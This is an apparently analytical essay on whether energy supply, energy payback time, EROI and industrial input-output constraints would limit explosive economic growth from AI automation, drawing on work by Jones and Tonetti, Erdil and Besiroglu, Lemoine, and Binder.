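Energy's elasticity depends heavily on how long firms have to adjust. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) find that US data fit only a very low short-run elasticity between energy and the combination of capital and labour. They described it in a 2019 version of the paper as "near Leontief", meaning firms use energy in almost fixed proportion to their other inputs. If σ were 0.05, the formula would cap output at 17 percent above its starting level.

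That calculation holds technology fixed, but Hassler and colleagues estimate that firms' technology began to save energy much faster after the oil shocks of the 1970s. They conclude that energy is much easier to replace over the long run. Their later global model, in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2022), has the same pattern and produces fairly stable cost shares alongside highly volatile prices. A stable share over several decades is therefore not evidence that firms can easily cope with a shortage this year or next.

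If new technology gets twice as much output from each unit of energy, the ceiling on output doubles, just as it would if the energy supply doubled. Once energy is the binding limit, output can grow only as fast as the combined growth in energy supply and energy efficiency. If efficiency improves by 3 percent a year, energy supply would have to grow by about 26 percent a year for output to grow by 30 percent.

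Economists disagree about what produced the savings. Çakır Melek and Orak (2023), in *The Role of Technology and Energy Substitution in Climate Change Mitigation*, let the ease of substituting equipment for energy vary over time. They can then explain most of the movement in energy's income share from 1963 to 2019 by the quantities of inputs firms used, without a separate stream of energy-saving inventions. Their result is somewhat encouraging for fast growth, since an economy that invests heavily replaces old equipment sooner, although building the replacements takes energy.

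How easily one kind of energy can replace another is a separate question, but it affects the damage from a shortage of any one fuel. Casey, Gao and Kruse-Andersen (2026), in *Some Macroeconomic Evidence on Substitution*, estimate that the elasticity between clean and dirty energy is well below 1 in the short run and rises slowly after a price shock to about 1 in the long run. Lebbe and Heylen (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy*, note that other estimates and assumptions range from less than 0.5 to 10, and conclude that modellers more often choose values that are too high than too low. They also find that investment in clean technology and infrastructure raises the elasticity. This fits the theoretical work of Growiec and Schumacher (2008), in which technical change overcomes resource limits if it keeps making renewable resources better substitutes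 for non-renewable ones.

None of these estimates comes from an economy that doubles every two or three years. At that speed, output could double several times before the long-run elasticity applied. AI might shorten this delay by inventing better motors and furnaces sooner, but firms would also have to manufacture and install them sooner. If they cannot, the low short-run elasticity would apply for most of an AI boom.

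### Weak links

The same mathematics applies when the scarce input is human labour. Economists often call such an input a "weak link" or an "O-ring", after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which output requires many tasks, all of them essential, and firms assign each task to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because capital can also replace labour by taking over whole tasks.

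Computers are another example. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. When the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below 1, an input's share of income falls as it becomes very plentiful.

Jones and Tonetti use the ceiling formula to estimate how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks. They replace energy's share in the formula with the cost share of all the other tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 1 percent at 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or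 two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from a newer article by Jones, in which cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and the gain is 19 percent. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2, so a lower elasticity offsets the larger share.

Erdil and Besiroglu get much bigger gains from a related formula. In their example, AI does 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost, the elasticity is 0.5, and output rises 100-fold. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a tenfold rise if the remaining tasks account for 10 percent of costs. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure is larger because they let the workers and other inputs freed by automation move to the remaining tasks, each of which then gets ten times as much. A redundant accountant can retrain as a nurse, for example, but automation doesn't free energy in the same way, because the machines that take over the accountant's work need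 power too. The tenfold figure is therefore the right one for a fixed supply of energy.

#### The historical accounting and the simulations

To learn how automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks in several US industries and estimate which ones machines did in each decade. For private business as a whole, the automated share of tasks rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. From these figures and official data, they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in overall productivity would not have happened.

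These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half as high as ChatGPT estimated, the estimated lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would change. That version projected output 19 percent above its old trend by 2060. In the March version, this changed to income per person 13 percent above trend.

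In both simulations, automation also speeds up research. In one, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the same rate as in private business since 1950, and growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show a somewhat faster version of this case, in which growth reaches 13 percent.

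Even in the slow simulation, the economy is heading for long-run growth of about 19 percent a year, but it takes an extremely long time to get there. For the first 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. After that it matters a great deal, because if people keep those tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at them.

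Jones and Tonetti's model includes no energy, materials or land, so it too can produce infinite income once machines do every task. Full automation removes labour as a weak link, but a scarce physical input would still limit growth. As Conversable Economist notes, AI will not create more land or natural resources. If energy limited growth the way the last 3 percent of tasks do, long-run growth would settle at the combined growth rate of energy supply and energy efficiency. That could be much more than 0.5 percent, because people can build more power stations.

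#### Is automation in the model too slow?

Critics mostly accept that weak links limit growth but argue that Jones and Tonetti's model removes them too slowly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, although firms would have enormous incentives to aim research at the bottlenecks. He also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that investment can multiply, and doubts that research productivity will stay the same once AI does much of the research. He concedes that proposing these changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

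The case of energy supports Coey's point about incentives well, since the oil shocks prompted a burst of research aimed at a bottleneck. But the argument has limits, because the short-run elasticity stayed close to zero while the new designs spread.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), model research in several sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth in their model can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Faster automation can relieve a bottleneck caused by tasks that nobody has automated yet, but it helps with energy only if it also leads to more power stations or to machines that need less power.

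The blog Bayesian Investor makes the most direct forecast against Jones and Tonetti. It predicts at least 30 percent growth by 2040 because it expects general-purpose robots to match human workers around 2030. The post notes that the data in the historical accounting end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. It also argues that the elasticity "ceases to matter" once human labour is no longer the weak link, and expects energy to be among the limits after that. But if energy becomes the weak link, its elasticity replaces labour's in the formula, so elasticity would still matter. Energy's elasticity seems to be even lower than labour's in the short run.

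### How much room there is to expand

Erdil and Besiroglu agree that resource limits must eventually stop growth, but judge it "unlikely" that this would happen soon enough to prevent explosive growth. They begin with a rough estimate from history. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck, population, appeared along the way. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance that another appears before growth becomes ten times faster again. After looking at energy, land and capital individually, they put their own estimate well below 40 percent.

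By their figures, the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as humanity uses, and built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow roughly 100-fold even if it needed energy and land in constant proportion. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take about 18 years. So if AI automated the economy within about 20 years, explosive growth could begin and continue for some time before energy or land limited it.

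This argument is fair, and its assumption of constant proportions is cautious. It is enough to show that the Earth is not too small for a burst of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth also requires only a single year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent.

In the ceiling formula, E is the energy that the economy can use this year. Sunlight counts toward E only once somebody has built the panels and power lines. If usable supply grows by 5 percent a year, a thousandfold margin of unused sunlight does not relieve a shortage.

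Their other reassurance is that returns to the inputs that investment can multiply are now well above the 0.68 that accelerating growth requires. With an elasticity below 1, these returns fall as the scarce input takes a larger share of costs. In the example with fixed energy and a starting share of 5 percent, they drop below 0.68 once output reaches 1.59 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.2, 6.4 times at 0.5, and more than 1,600 times at 0.8. Today's returns are therefore a poor guide to returns during a boom unless the elasticity is fairly high.

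Erdil and Besiroglu recognise that the speed of building matters, and treat it as a question about capital. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its fastest, the best rate on record. Explosive growth of 30 percent a year would be double that, which is not absurd with AI to help. But China could buy oil, ore and advanced machinery from a world economy much larger than its own, and the world as a whole has no outside supplier. It would have to produce the extra energy itself, using machines that took energy to make.

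## Energy that takes energy to produce

People can increase the energy supply by building more power stations, but making the steel, copper, glass and silicon in them takes energy. Some of this year's energy therefore has to go into building next year's supply, and that share is larger when the supply grows faster.

### Payback time and the limit on growth

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. A solar farm that takes 100 units of energy to build and produces 50 units a year has a payback time of two years.

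Suppose an economy gets all its energy from farms like this, and together they produce E units a year. To grow at rate g, it must add farms that produce g · E a year. Every unit of yearly production costs T units of energy to build, where T is the payback time in years, so

energy spent on building = g · E · T

share of all energy spent on building = g · T

That share cannot exceed 1, so g cannot exceed 1/T. The rate g is continuously compounded, so it is lower than the annual figure when growth is fast (30 percent a year is a g of 0.26). With a two-year payback, g can be at most 0.5, or 65 percent a year, and an economy growing that fast would have no energy left for anything except building solar farms. Growth of 2 percent a year would take 4 percent of the economy's energy, and growth of 30 percent a year would take 52 percent. Replacing worn-out farms adds several percentage points at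 low growth but almost nothing at high growth, because nearly all the equipment is new.

A single industry can exceed this limit for a while by using energy from the rest of the economy, as the solar industry once did. pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013) describes research by Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford, which found that around 2008 the industry used 75 percent more energy to make and install panels than its panels produced. In the formula's terms, g · T was 1.75. Dale explained in Industrial Info Resources' *Inside Power* that the industry was doubling every two years or less, so it kept installing new panels before the old ones had produced as much energy as they took to make and install. If it doubled every two years, the energy payback time must have been about five years, or less if it doubled faster.

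Dale and Benson concluded that the solar industry probably became a net producer of energy in 2012. According to RenewEconomy's *Solar keeps on getting better*, which uses Fraunhofer Institute data, solar power grew 34 percent a year from 2010 to 2020, and typical systems have an energy payback time of a year or less. At that growth rate and a one-year payback, making new panels uses 29 percent of the energy that existing panels produce. The industry was still growing fast, so it left its deficit mainly because panels came to need less energy to make. Sunnier sites could shorten the payback further without new technology. When Dale and Benson published their work, Germany had about 40 percent of the world's installed panels, and Dale told SciTechDaily that the sunshine there "isn't that great".

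Coal and gas plants covered most of the solar industry's energy deficit, and they could do so again early in an AI boom. But a world that ran entirely on solar panels would have no other energy source to draw on, so the limit would apply in full.

### Energy return on energy invested

Much of the research on this subject uses a different measure, energy return on energy invested (EROI), which is the energy obtained per unit of energy spent on obtaining it. For equipment that takes energy to build but not to run,

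EROI = lifetime / payback time

A solar panel that lasts 25 years and takes one year to generate the energy used to make it has an energy return on investment (EROI) of 25. An economy that isn't growing has to use 1/EROI of its energy to replace old energy equipment. That leaves 96 percent for other uses at an EROI of 25, 90 percent at 10, 80 percent at 5 and 50 percent at 2. The share left over changes little when EROI is high but falls steeply when it is low, a pattern energy researchers call the "net energy cliff".

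EROI alone doesn't determine how fast an energy supply can grow. A panel that lasts 25 years and takes two and a half years to generate the energy used to make it has an EROI of 10. So does a panel that lasts one year and takes five weeks to generate that energy. An economy powered by the long-lived panels could double no faster than every 21 months, while one powered by the short-lived panels could double as often as every 25 days.

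### Lemoine's energy ladder

*Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) adds energy production to a standard growth model and works out the economy's long-run state with different energy sources. Output depends on labour, capital and energy through a Cobb-Douglas production function. In most of the analysis, technology never improves, so any lasting growth in output per head has to come from energy.

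Biomass, such as firewood and crops, comes from a fixed amount of land. As population grows, each person has less land and therefore less energy, and output per head eventually falls towards zero unless technology improves fast enough. If energy had an exponent of 0.3 in producing output, land had an exponent of 0.5 in producing energy, and population grew by 1 percent a year, technology would have to improve by 0.15 percent a year to keep output per head from falling.

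Coal removes this drag because a growing population can open and work more mines. Output per head then stays constant without technical progress and grows with any progress at all. This result assumes that coal is abundant or that people keep finding new deposits at least as fast as the population grows.

Oil is riskier because pressure pushes it out of an open well, and extra workers cannot make it flow faster, so producing more energy requires drilling more wells. If drilling needs energy that labour and machines can't easily replace, and each well yields too little, keeping output per head constant would take more energy for drilling than the whole economy produces. Output per head would then fall, though perhaps very slowly. In a simulation where wells are half as productive as they need to be to prevent this decline, it falls by 0.03 percent a year.

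Like oil wells, solar panels take energy at the start and then produce it with little further work, so the same danger exists if they yield too little. But factories make panels, so their number doesn't depend on finding deposits, as the number of oil wells does. Lemoine finds that, of these sources, only panels can drive growth in output per head by themselves, and that they can do so in two ways.

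In the first case, energy easily replaces labour and other inputs in making panels, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, and solar energy becomes the main input to making more panels. Evidence from a related industry isn't encouraging. Lemoine cites a rather imprecise estimate of 0.42 for the elasticity between energy and other inputs in resource mining.

The second way is automation, which works even with an elasticity of exactly 1. Robots and energy make both solar panels and more robots. More energy without more robots would bring diminishing returns, but doubling both doubles the production of panels and robots. As long as sunny land and minerals remain plentiful, no input is fixed, so production can keep growing at a steady rate. This growth occurs only if panels and robots are productive enough to replace what wears out and still give investors a sufficient return.

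#### The condition on EROI

Lemoine expresses the danger of decline as a threshold: EROI has to exceed 1 plus the growth rate of population. With population growing by 1 percent a year, that is only 1.01, which looks remarkably easy to meet. But he doesn't measure EROI over the lifetime of the equipment. His version is

EROI = 1 + (increase in energy supply) / (energy invested)

with both quantities measured at the same moment. If the energy supply grows at rate g, the increase is g · E, and the condition EROI > 1 + g simplifies to energy invested < E. In other words, the energy industry can't use all the energy. This is the payback limit again, in another form. Panels with a lifetime EROI of 25 would have an EROI of only about 1.2 on Lemoine's measure, in an economy whose energy supply grew by 1 percent a year. The threshold of 1.01 therefore can't be compared with the minimum values of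 5 or 10 that other researchers propose. Nor is it a reliable warning sign, because in Lemoine's simulations EROI can stay above the threshold while output per head is already falling.

#### How much growth the loop produces

Growth that continues forever can still be slow. In Lemoine's robot economy, people still do all the work outside the panel and robot factories, and the growth of output per head equals the growth of energy per head multiplied by

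energy's exponent / (energy's exponent + labour's exponent)

With exponents of 0.05 and 0.6, the multiplier is about one thirteenth. If energy per head grew by 30 percent a year, output per head would grow by only about 2 percent a year. If robots also did the rest of the work, output could grow as fast as the energy supply, so automating ordinary jobs matters at least as much as automating panel factories.

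The December 2025 paper, which appears to be the latest version, identifies what has to be true for solar energy to drive growth but doesn't show whether real panels and robots meet these conditions. Its quantitative section is unfinished, with missing figures and incomplete sentences, so the numbers needed to check the conditions have to come from other sources.

### How short could the payback time get?

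*The AI industrial explosion part 4* (Binder, 2026) estimates payback times for different industries using US data on what each industry buys from every other, adjusted for an economy in which robots and computers do all the work and factories run at emergency intensity. If this economy ran entirely on solar electricity, electricity would have a payback time of 1.6 years, by far the longest of the industries listed. Steel mills could produce enough steel to replace themselves in under three weeks, and machine-tool makers could do the same with machine tools in about a month.

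A payback of 1.6 years limits growth to about 90 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent would be possible but would take about two fifths of all electricity. In the version of the economy that still uses today's fuels, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate across all industries only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools then limit growth.

Today's solar panels contain a lot of material that only serves to keep them working outdoors for decades. An economy that doubled every few months would have little use for that durability, since panels from even two years earlier would make up a tiny part of its supply. Binder therefore designs a system to last one year. Its panels are thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground. Iron-air batteries provide electricity at night, and aluminium power lines carry it 1,000 kilometres.

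For each watt of average power delivered, the panels take 0.15 megajoules of energy to make, the batteries 0.17, and the cables, converters and power lines 0.57. The total is 0.90 megajoules after rounding. One watt is one joule per second, so the system delivers that much energy in about 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. The cables, converters and power lines account for nearly two thirds of the total, so this time depends heavily on transmission distance. It takes 4.3 days without long power lines and 28 days with 3,000 kilometres of them.

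Somebody also has to build the factories. In a slow economy, a factory's energy cost is spread over many years of production and hardly matters. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, most factories have only just started work, so each panel has to bear much more of the cost. Binder's estimates imply

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 · g

where g is growth per day. Setting g equal to 1 divided by this payback time gives a limit of 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year, with a payback of nearly 19 days. The time needed to process materials and build the factories lowers the limit to 16 a year.

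| What the calculation includes | Limit on g, per year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present solar power in an electrified economy | 0.64 | 13 months |
| Minimal design, energy payback only | 35 | 7 days |
| Minimal design with processing delays | 29 | 9 days |
| Minimal design with factories, no delays | 20 | 13 days |
| Minimal design with factories and delays | 16 | 16 days |
| Minimal design with factories like today's, no delays | 7.8 | 32 days |

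#### The untested parts

Nobody has built this system. The panels use tandem perovskite cells, which stack two light-absorbing layers and have reached high efficiency in laboratories, but manufacturers don't yet make them at scale. Wagner, Suo and colleagues (2024), in *The resource demands of multi-terawatt-scale perovskite tandem photovoltaics*, judge large-scale production feasible, but they add that manufacturers urgently need to show that they can scale up the supply of some materials. The panels would also have to survive a year outdoors inside plastic film, and one of the battery catalysts has worked for only hundreds of hours. Binder used the AI model Claude to design the lightest workable version of each of 36 kinds of factory and to estimate how quickly robots could build them. Most would take two to three weeks by these estimates.

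The main uncertainty is how little material a working energy system can contain and how long it will last. The energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium, steel or plastic is much better established. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, so that energy is less likely to turn out much higher or lower than expected.

If a real system took ten times as much energy to make as Binder estimates and still lasted only a year, its payback would be 104 days and its EROI 3.5. Growth of 30 percent a year would take about a third of its output, mostly to replace worn-out film. Ordinary panels with a one-year payback would need only 26 percent of theirs. The short-lived design would still permit much faster growth than ordinary panels, but it would be a poor choice for an economy growing by 30 percent a year. Explosive growth as economists usually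 define it doesn't depend on this design, though doubling every few months probably requires something like it.

All these numbers are upper bounds. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips, which need longer supply chains, could well limit growth more than energy does.

### The dispute over minimum EROI

Other researchers worry about whether solar and wind power can sustain even the present economy. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026) cites earlier work that puts the EROI needed by a modern industrial society at about 7 to 10. Lemoine collects estimates of this minimum that include 5, about 10 and 11, and one study's range of 1.1 to 15. Two analyses find an EROI of around 5 for a whole renewable energy system, which would be below most of these minimums. Others argue that the EROI of renewables is already fairly high and will keep rising as the technology improves.

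The case for these minimums is weaker than it looks. A society with an EROI of 10 has 90 percent of its energy left for other uses, and one with an EROI of 5 has 80 percent. The second society could make up the difference by producing 12.5 percent more energy. That would cost money, but it is hard to see why it would make hospitals or universities impossible. Some of the minimums are also based on historical links between energy spending and growth, which depend on the prices and technology of the time.

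However, the difference between 5 and 10 matters greatly for explosive growth. The table is for equipment that lasts 25 years and requires all its energy input at the start.

| EROI | Energy left for other uses without growth | Payback time | Fastest possible growth | Energy needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 96% | 1 year | 172% a year | 26% |
| 10 | 90% | 2.5 years | 49% a year | 66% |
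| 5 | 80% | 5 years | 22% a year | More than 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 8.3 years | 12% a year | More than 100% |

If whole renewable systems had an energy return on investment (EROI) of 5 and a lifetime of 25 years, they could not expand by 30 percent a year without outside energy. The limit on growth would be somewhat higher if part of the invested energy went to running the system, since that part isn't needed before the system starts producing. The pessimistic estimates are also several years old, and solar panels have improved since. But they include batteries, grids and spare capacity, which the usual one-year energy payback figure for panels leaves out.

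### Why published figures differ

The EROI of a panel or an oil well depends on where the analyst draws the boundary around the energy system. With a one-year lifetime, Binder's design has an EROI of about 205 if the analyst counts only the energy used to make the panels, and 35 if the analyst also counts the batteries, cables and power lines. The second figure is the relevant one for growth because an economy needs electricity at night and far from the panels.

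Analysts also disagree about how to add up different forms of energy. Suppose a panel takes three units of fuel to make and produces one unit of electricity a year. If all units count equally, the payback time is three years. If each unit of electricity counts as the fuel a power station would have burned to generate it, roughly three units, the payback time is one year. Both methods are legitimate for different purposes. For an economy that runs entirely on solar electricity, the useful comparison is between the electricity used to build panels and the electricity they deliver.

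Analysts also disagree about what counts as energy invested. *What Do EROIs Measure?* (2026) criticises formulas that confuse energy products with the energy used to produce them, which exaggerates the energy invested and makes comparisons between energy sources misleading. It argues that the energy a system delivers to society matters more than the efficiency of the production process. Some analysts also count the energy that energy workers use at home. In an automated economy, this household use would shrink and the energy used by robots would take its place.

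### Growth models that include net energy

A few researchers have built these relationships into models of the whole economy. *Rethinking Growth* (2025) rewrites the standard growth model in terms of energy and calculates EROI within it by comparing the energy that investment adds with the energy lost to wear. Net gains shrink as losses approach the energy added, much as diminishing returns end growth in a model with machines alone.

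In a model by Victor Court, Pierre-André Jouvet and Frédéric Lantz (2018), the cost of producing energy depends on physical limits, and technology means how efficiently an economy turns raw energy into useful work. The model reproduces the historical change from slow growth on renewable energy to fast growth on fossil fuels. In some simulations of the return to renewables, output peaks and then falls. A carbon price can soften the fall, depending on how governments use the revenue.

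MEDEAS, a European model of the world's economy, energy and materials, calculates EROI year by year. Iñigo Capellán-Pérez and colleagues (2019) used it to simulate a rapid change to fully renewable electricity by 2060. The EROI of the energy system fell from about 12 to about 3 by mid-century, then settled near 5. The dip has the same cause as the solar industry's energy deficit around 2008. A rapid build-out uses energy to make equipment before that equipment has produced most of its energy. An AI boom that had to expand its energy supply much faster would produce a deeper dip, unless energy payback times had fallen by then.

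HARMONEY, a model by Carey King of the University of Texas at Austin, adds money and debt. Building and running machines in the model requires a natural resource that people also need to live. When extraction of the resource peaks, output stops growing, and workers and owners then compete for what remains. Profits fall to zero if workers can defend their wages; otherwise, wages decline and some profit remains. Most AI growth models omit this kind of feedback, in which a physical shortage reduces the profits that pay for new investment.

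None of these models includes robots that can build power stations, so their peaks and declines are better evidence about a society that expands its energy supply through human labour and gradual technical progress than about the automated economy in Binder's calculations.

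## How fast a fully automated industry could reproduce itself

An automated economy would need steel mills, machine-tool plants, chip factories and power stations, and each needs products from the others before it can expand. The most detailed attempt to calculate how fast they could all grow together is *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

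### Input-output tables

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The entries for aluminium smelting give the ore, electricity and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners later used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

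Most growth models treat bulldozers and bridges as amounts of the same thing, capital, so they can't represent a shortage of machine tools. An input-output table lists bulldozers and bridges separately, and companion tables record the machines and buildings each industry owns. Growth calculations need both kinds of table because a smelter uses up electricity every day but keeps the same furnace for years.

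### The Von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes beyond its running needs. Economists call this maximum the Von Neumann growth rate. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes the problem as a search for the mix of production processes that gives the largest possible ρ, where the output of every good is at least ρ times the amount of that good used in production. The condition has to hold for every good because an economy that triples its steel but only doubles its electricity can't triple its steel again in the next round. If the largest possible ρ is below 1, the economy shrinks.

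Two industries are enough to show how the calculation works:

| Industry | Energy used up per unit of output | Machines needed to produce one unit a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Energy | 0.1 | 2 |

Let M be the number of machines the economy makes in a year and E its yearly energy output. If households take nothing, energy output equals what the two industries use:

E = 0.2 · M + 0.1 · E, so E = 0.222 · M

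The number of machines at work in both industries is

0.5 · M + 2 · E = 0.944 · M

New machines expand both industries at the same rate g, so

M = g · 0.944 · M, which gives g = 1 / 0.944 = 1.06 a year

At this rate, which is continuously compounded like the others in this section, the economy doubles in just under eight months. If a unit of yearly energy output needed 5 machines instead of 2, the rate would fall to 0.62 a year and doubling would take 13 months. If energy were free, the rate would rise to 2 a year and doubling would take four months. If machines wore out at 10 percent a year, each of these three rates would be 0.1 lower.

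The 0.944 is a time in years, the sum of two parts. Machines take half a year to make an equal number of machines. The energy industry takes 0.44 years to recover the energy used to make its own machines. Each unit of yearly output requires two machines, which together take 0.4 units of energy to make, and running the industry uses 10 percent of the output. The energy limit alone would allow growth of 2.25 a year, more than twice the true maximum, because it ignores the capacity needed to make the machines.

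The solution also fixes the relative size of each industry. In this example, 47 percent of all machines must be in the energy industry, and an economy with a different mix can't grow at 1.06 a year until its mix changes. Results known as turnpike theorems show that, over a long enough period, the quickest way to produce the goods a planner finally wants is nearly always to move to the fastest-growing mix, keep it for most of the time, and switch to the desired goods near the end.

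With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes

x = A · x + g · B · x

where x lists the output of every industry, A gives the inputs that each industry uses up, including replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the machines and buildings that each needs. A computer then finds the one value of g at which every industry has a positive output.

### A US economy without workers

Binder applied this equation to a version of the 2017 US tables that covers 398 industries. He added public infrastructure that private industry depends on, such as roads and water systems, which raised the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He then replaced all workers with the products of two new industries, one that builds robot bodies and one that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000, works around the clock and does the physical work of about four people. A server costs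 $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the mental work of 130 people. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

Growth depends heavily on how many hours a week plants run, so Binder calculated it for four levels of use. The lowest is the current US level. At "full production", plants leave no machine idle during existing shifts. At "emergency" use, they run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance and tool changes. The highest is a theoretical maximum of 168 hours a week, with no stops. The table's rows are cumulative.

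| What the calculation includes | Current use | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Household consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The rate of 0.59 a year at emergency use means the economy grows 80 percent a year and doubles every 1.2 years, assuming people consume nothing. In the last row, a planner weighs consumption today against consumption later and reinvests a little over half. Growth then falls to 0.32 a year, or 38 percent, and the economy doubles every 2.2 years. At today's plant hours, the rate in that row is 0.23, or 26 percent a year, slightly below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

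In the fastest-growing economy, construction would make up 20 percent of output, up from 5 percent today, and machinery 17 percent, up from 1 percent. Robot manufacturing and data centres together would take only 2 percent. Even so, in Binder's results, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lowers the growth rate at emergency use by more than 40 percent, from 0.79 to 0.46, although he writes that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not affect the rate significantly. The lower rate still means growth of 58 percent a year before lags and consumption.

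Other countries give similar results. Using coarser data and assuming free labour, Binder calculated rates from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, with 0.54 for the US. He excluded the United Kingdom and Ireland because their data were faulty. He could not find reliable figures for China, but told a commenter that he expected somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

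The choice of fuel matters more. Binder's main estimate allows for poorer ores and a cleaner power supply by doubling the capital that mining, oil and gas need, which lowers the emergency rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. Replacing fossil fuels completely lowers the rate to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, at costs projected for 2030. The main estimate's lags and consumption would reduce those rates to roughly 0.2, or growth of 22 to 25 percent a year. A commenter pointed out that four hours of storage is much too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed. An economy that gave up fossil fuels but kept today's methods might therefore grow somewhat less than 30 percent a year, even with its factories running day and night.

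### How construction lags enter the equation

A construction lag is the time between committing resources to new capacity and getting the first output from it. In a growing economy, the machines that start work today came from a smaller economy some time ago. If the lag is L years, output today must be e^(gL) times as large as the additions that are starting work today, so the equation becomes

x = A · x + g · e^(gL) · B · x

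A one-year lag raises the capital requirement by only 2 percent when growth is 2 percent a year, but by 123 percent at a rate of 0.8 a year, because the economy could have more than doubled while the half-built factory stood idle. Lags slow growth, but they add less to the capital requirement when growth is slower, so growth settles at a rate above zero. In the two-industry example, the rate falls from 1.06 to 0.73 with a lag of six months, 0.59 with one year, 0.44 with two years and 0.27 with five years. Even with a five-year lag, that very simple economy could still grow 31 percent a year if it reinvested everything and its machines never wore out.

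Lags also weaken the effect of other improvements. In the example, free energy nearly doubles the growth rate when there is no lag, but with a one-year lag it raises the rate only from 0.59 to 0.85. Once machines can copy themselves quickly, the lag before the new machines start work takes up most of the remaining time.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses average lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so the average lag is only about half the building time, and six months corresponds to a year-long project. If projects took four years, the average lag would be two years, and the emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.48 before the allowances for mining and consumption. Long construction times alone therefore don't rule out explosive growth.

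In his later work, Binder gives each industry its own lag and excludes permits and other administrative delays. He also excludes waiting times for turbines and transformers, which he attributes to order backlogs rather than manufacturing time. This is reasonable for steady growth but less so for the first few years. A backlog means that the factories are too small, and although the equation already accounts for their expansion, they would still be too small in those early years.

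### The first doubling takes longest

The US economy is far from the mix of industries that would grow fastest. It has plenty of restaurants and houses but few machine-tool plants and hardly any autonomous robots. To estimate how long the shift to that mix would take, Binder modelled the economy as 71 groups of industries and found that electricity generation would double in about four years after full automation and again in another two.

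In the model, a planner chooses which industries to expand at each moment without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start from a small base. Electricity production takes much longer to double because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder therefore uses energy output to measure the size of the whole economy. With day-and-night operation, a half-year lag and half of output reinvested, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in a further 2.3. Most of the combinations of assumptions he considers plausible give four to five years for the first doubling. If the economy reinvested only 30 percent and the lag were a full year, the first doubling would take 6.7 years.

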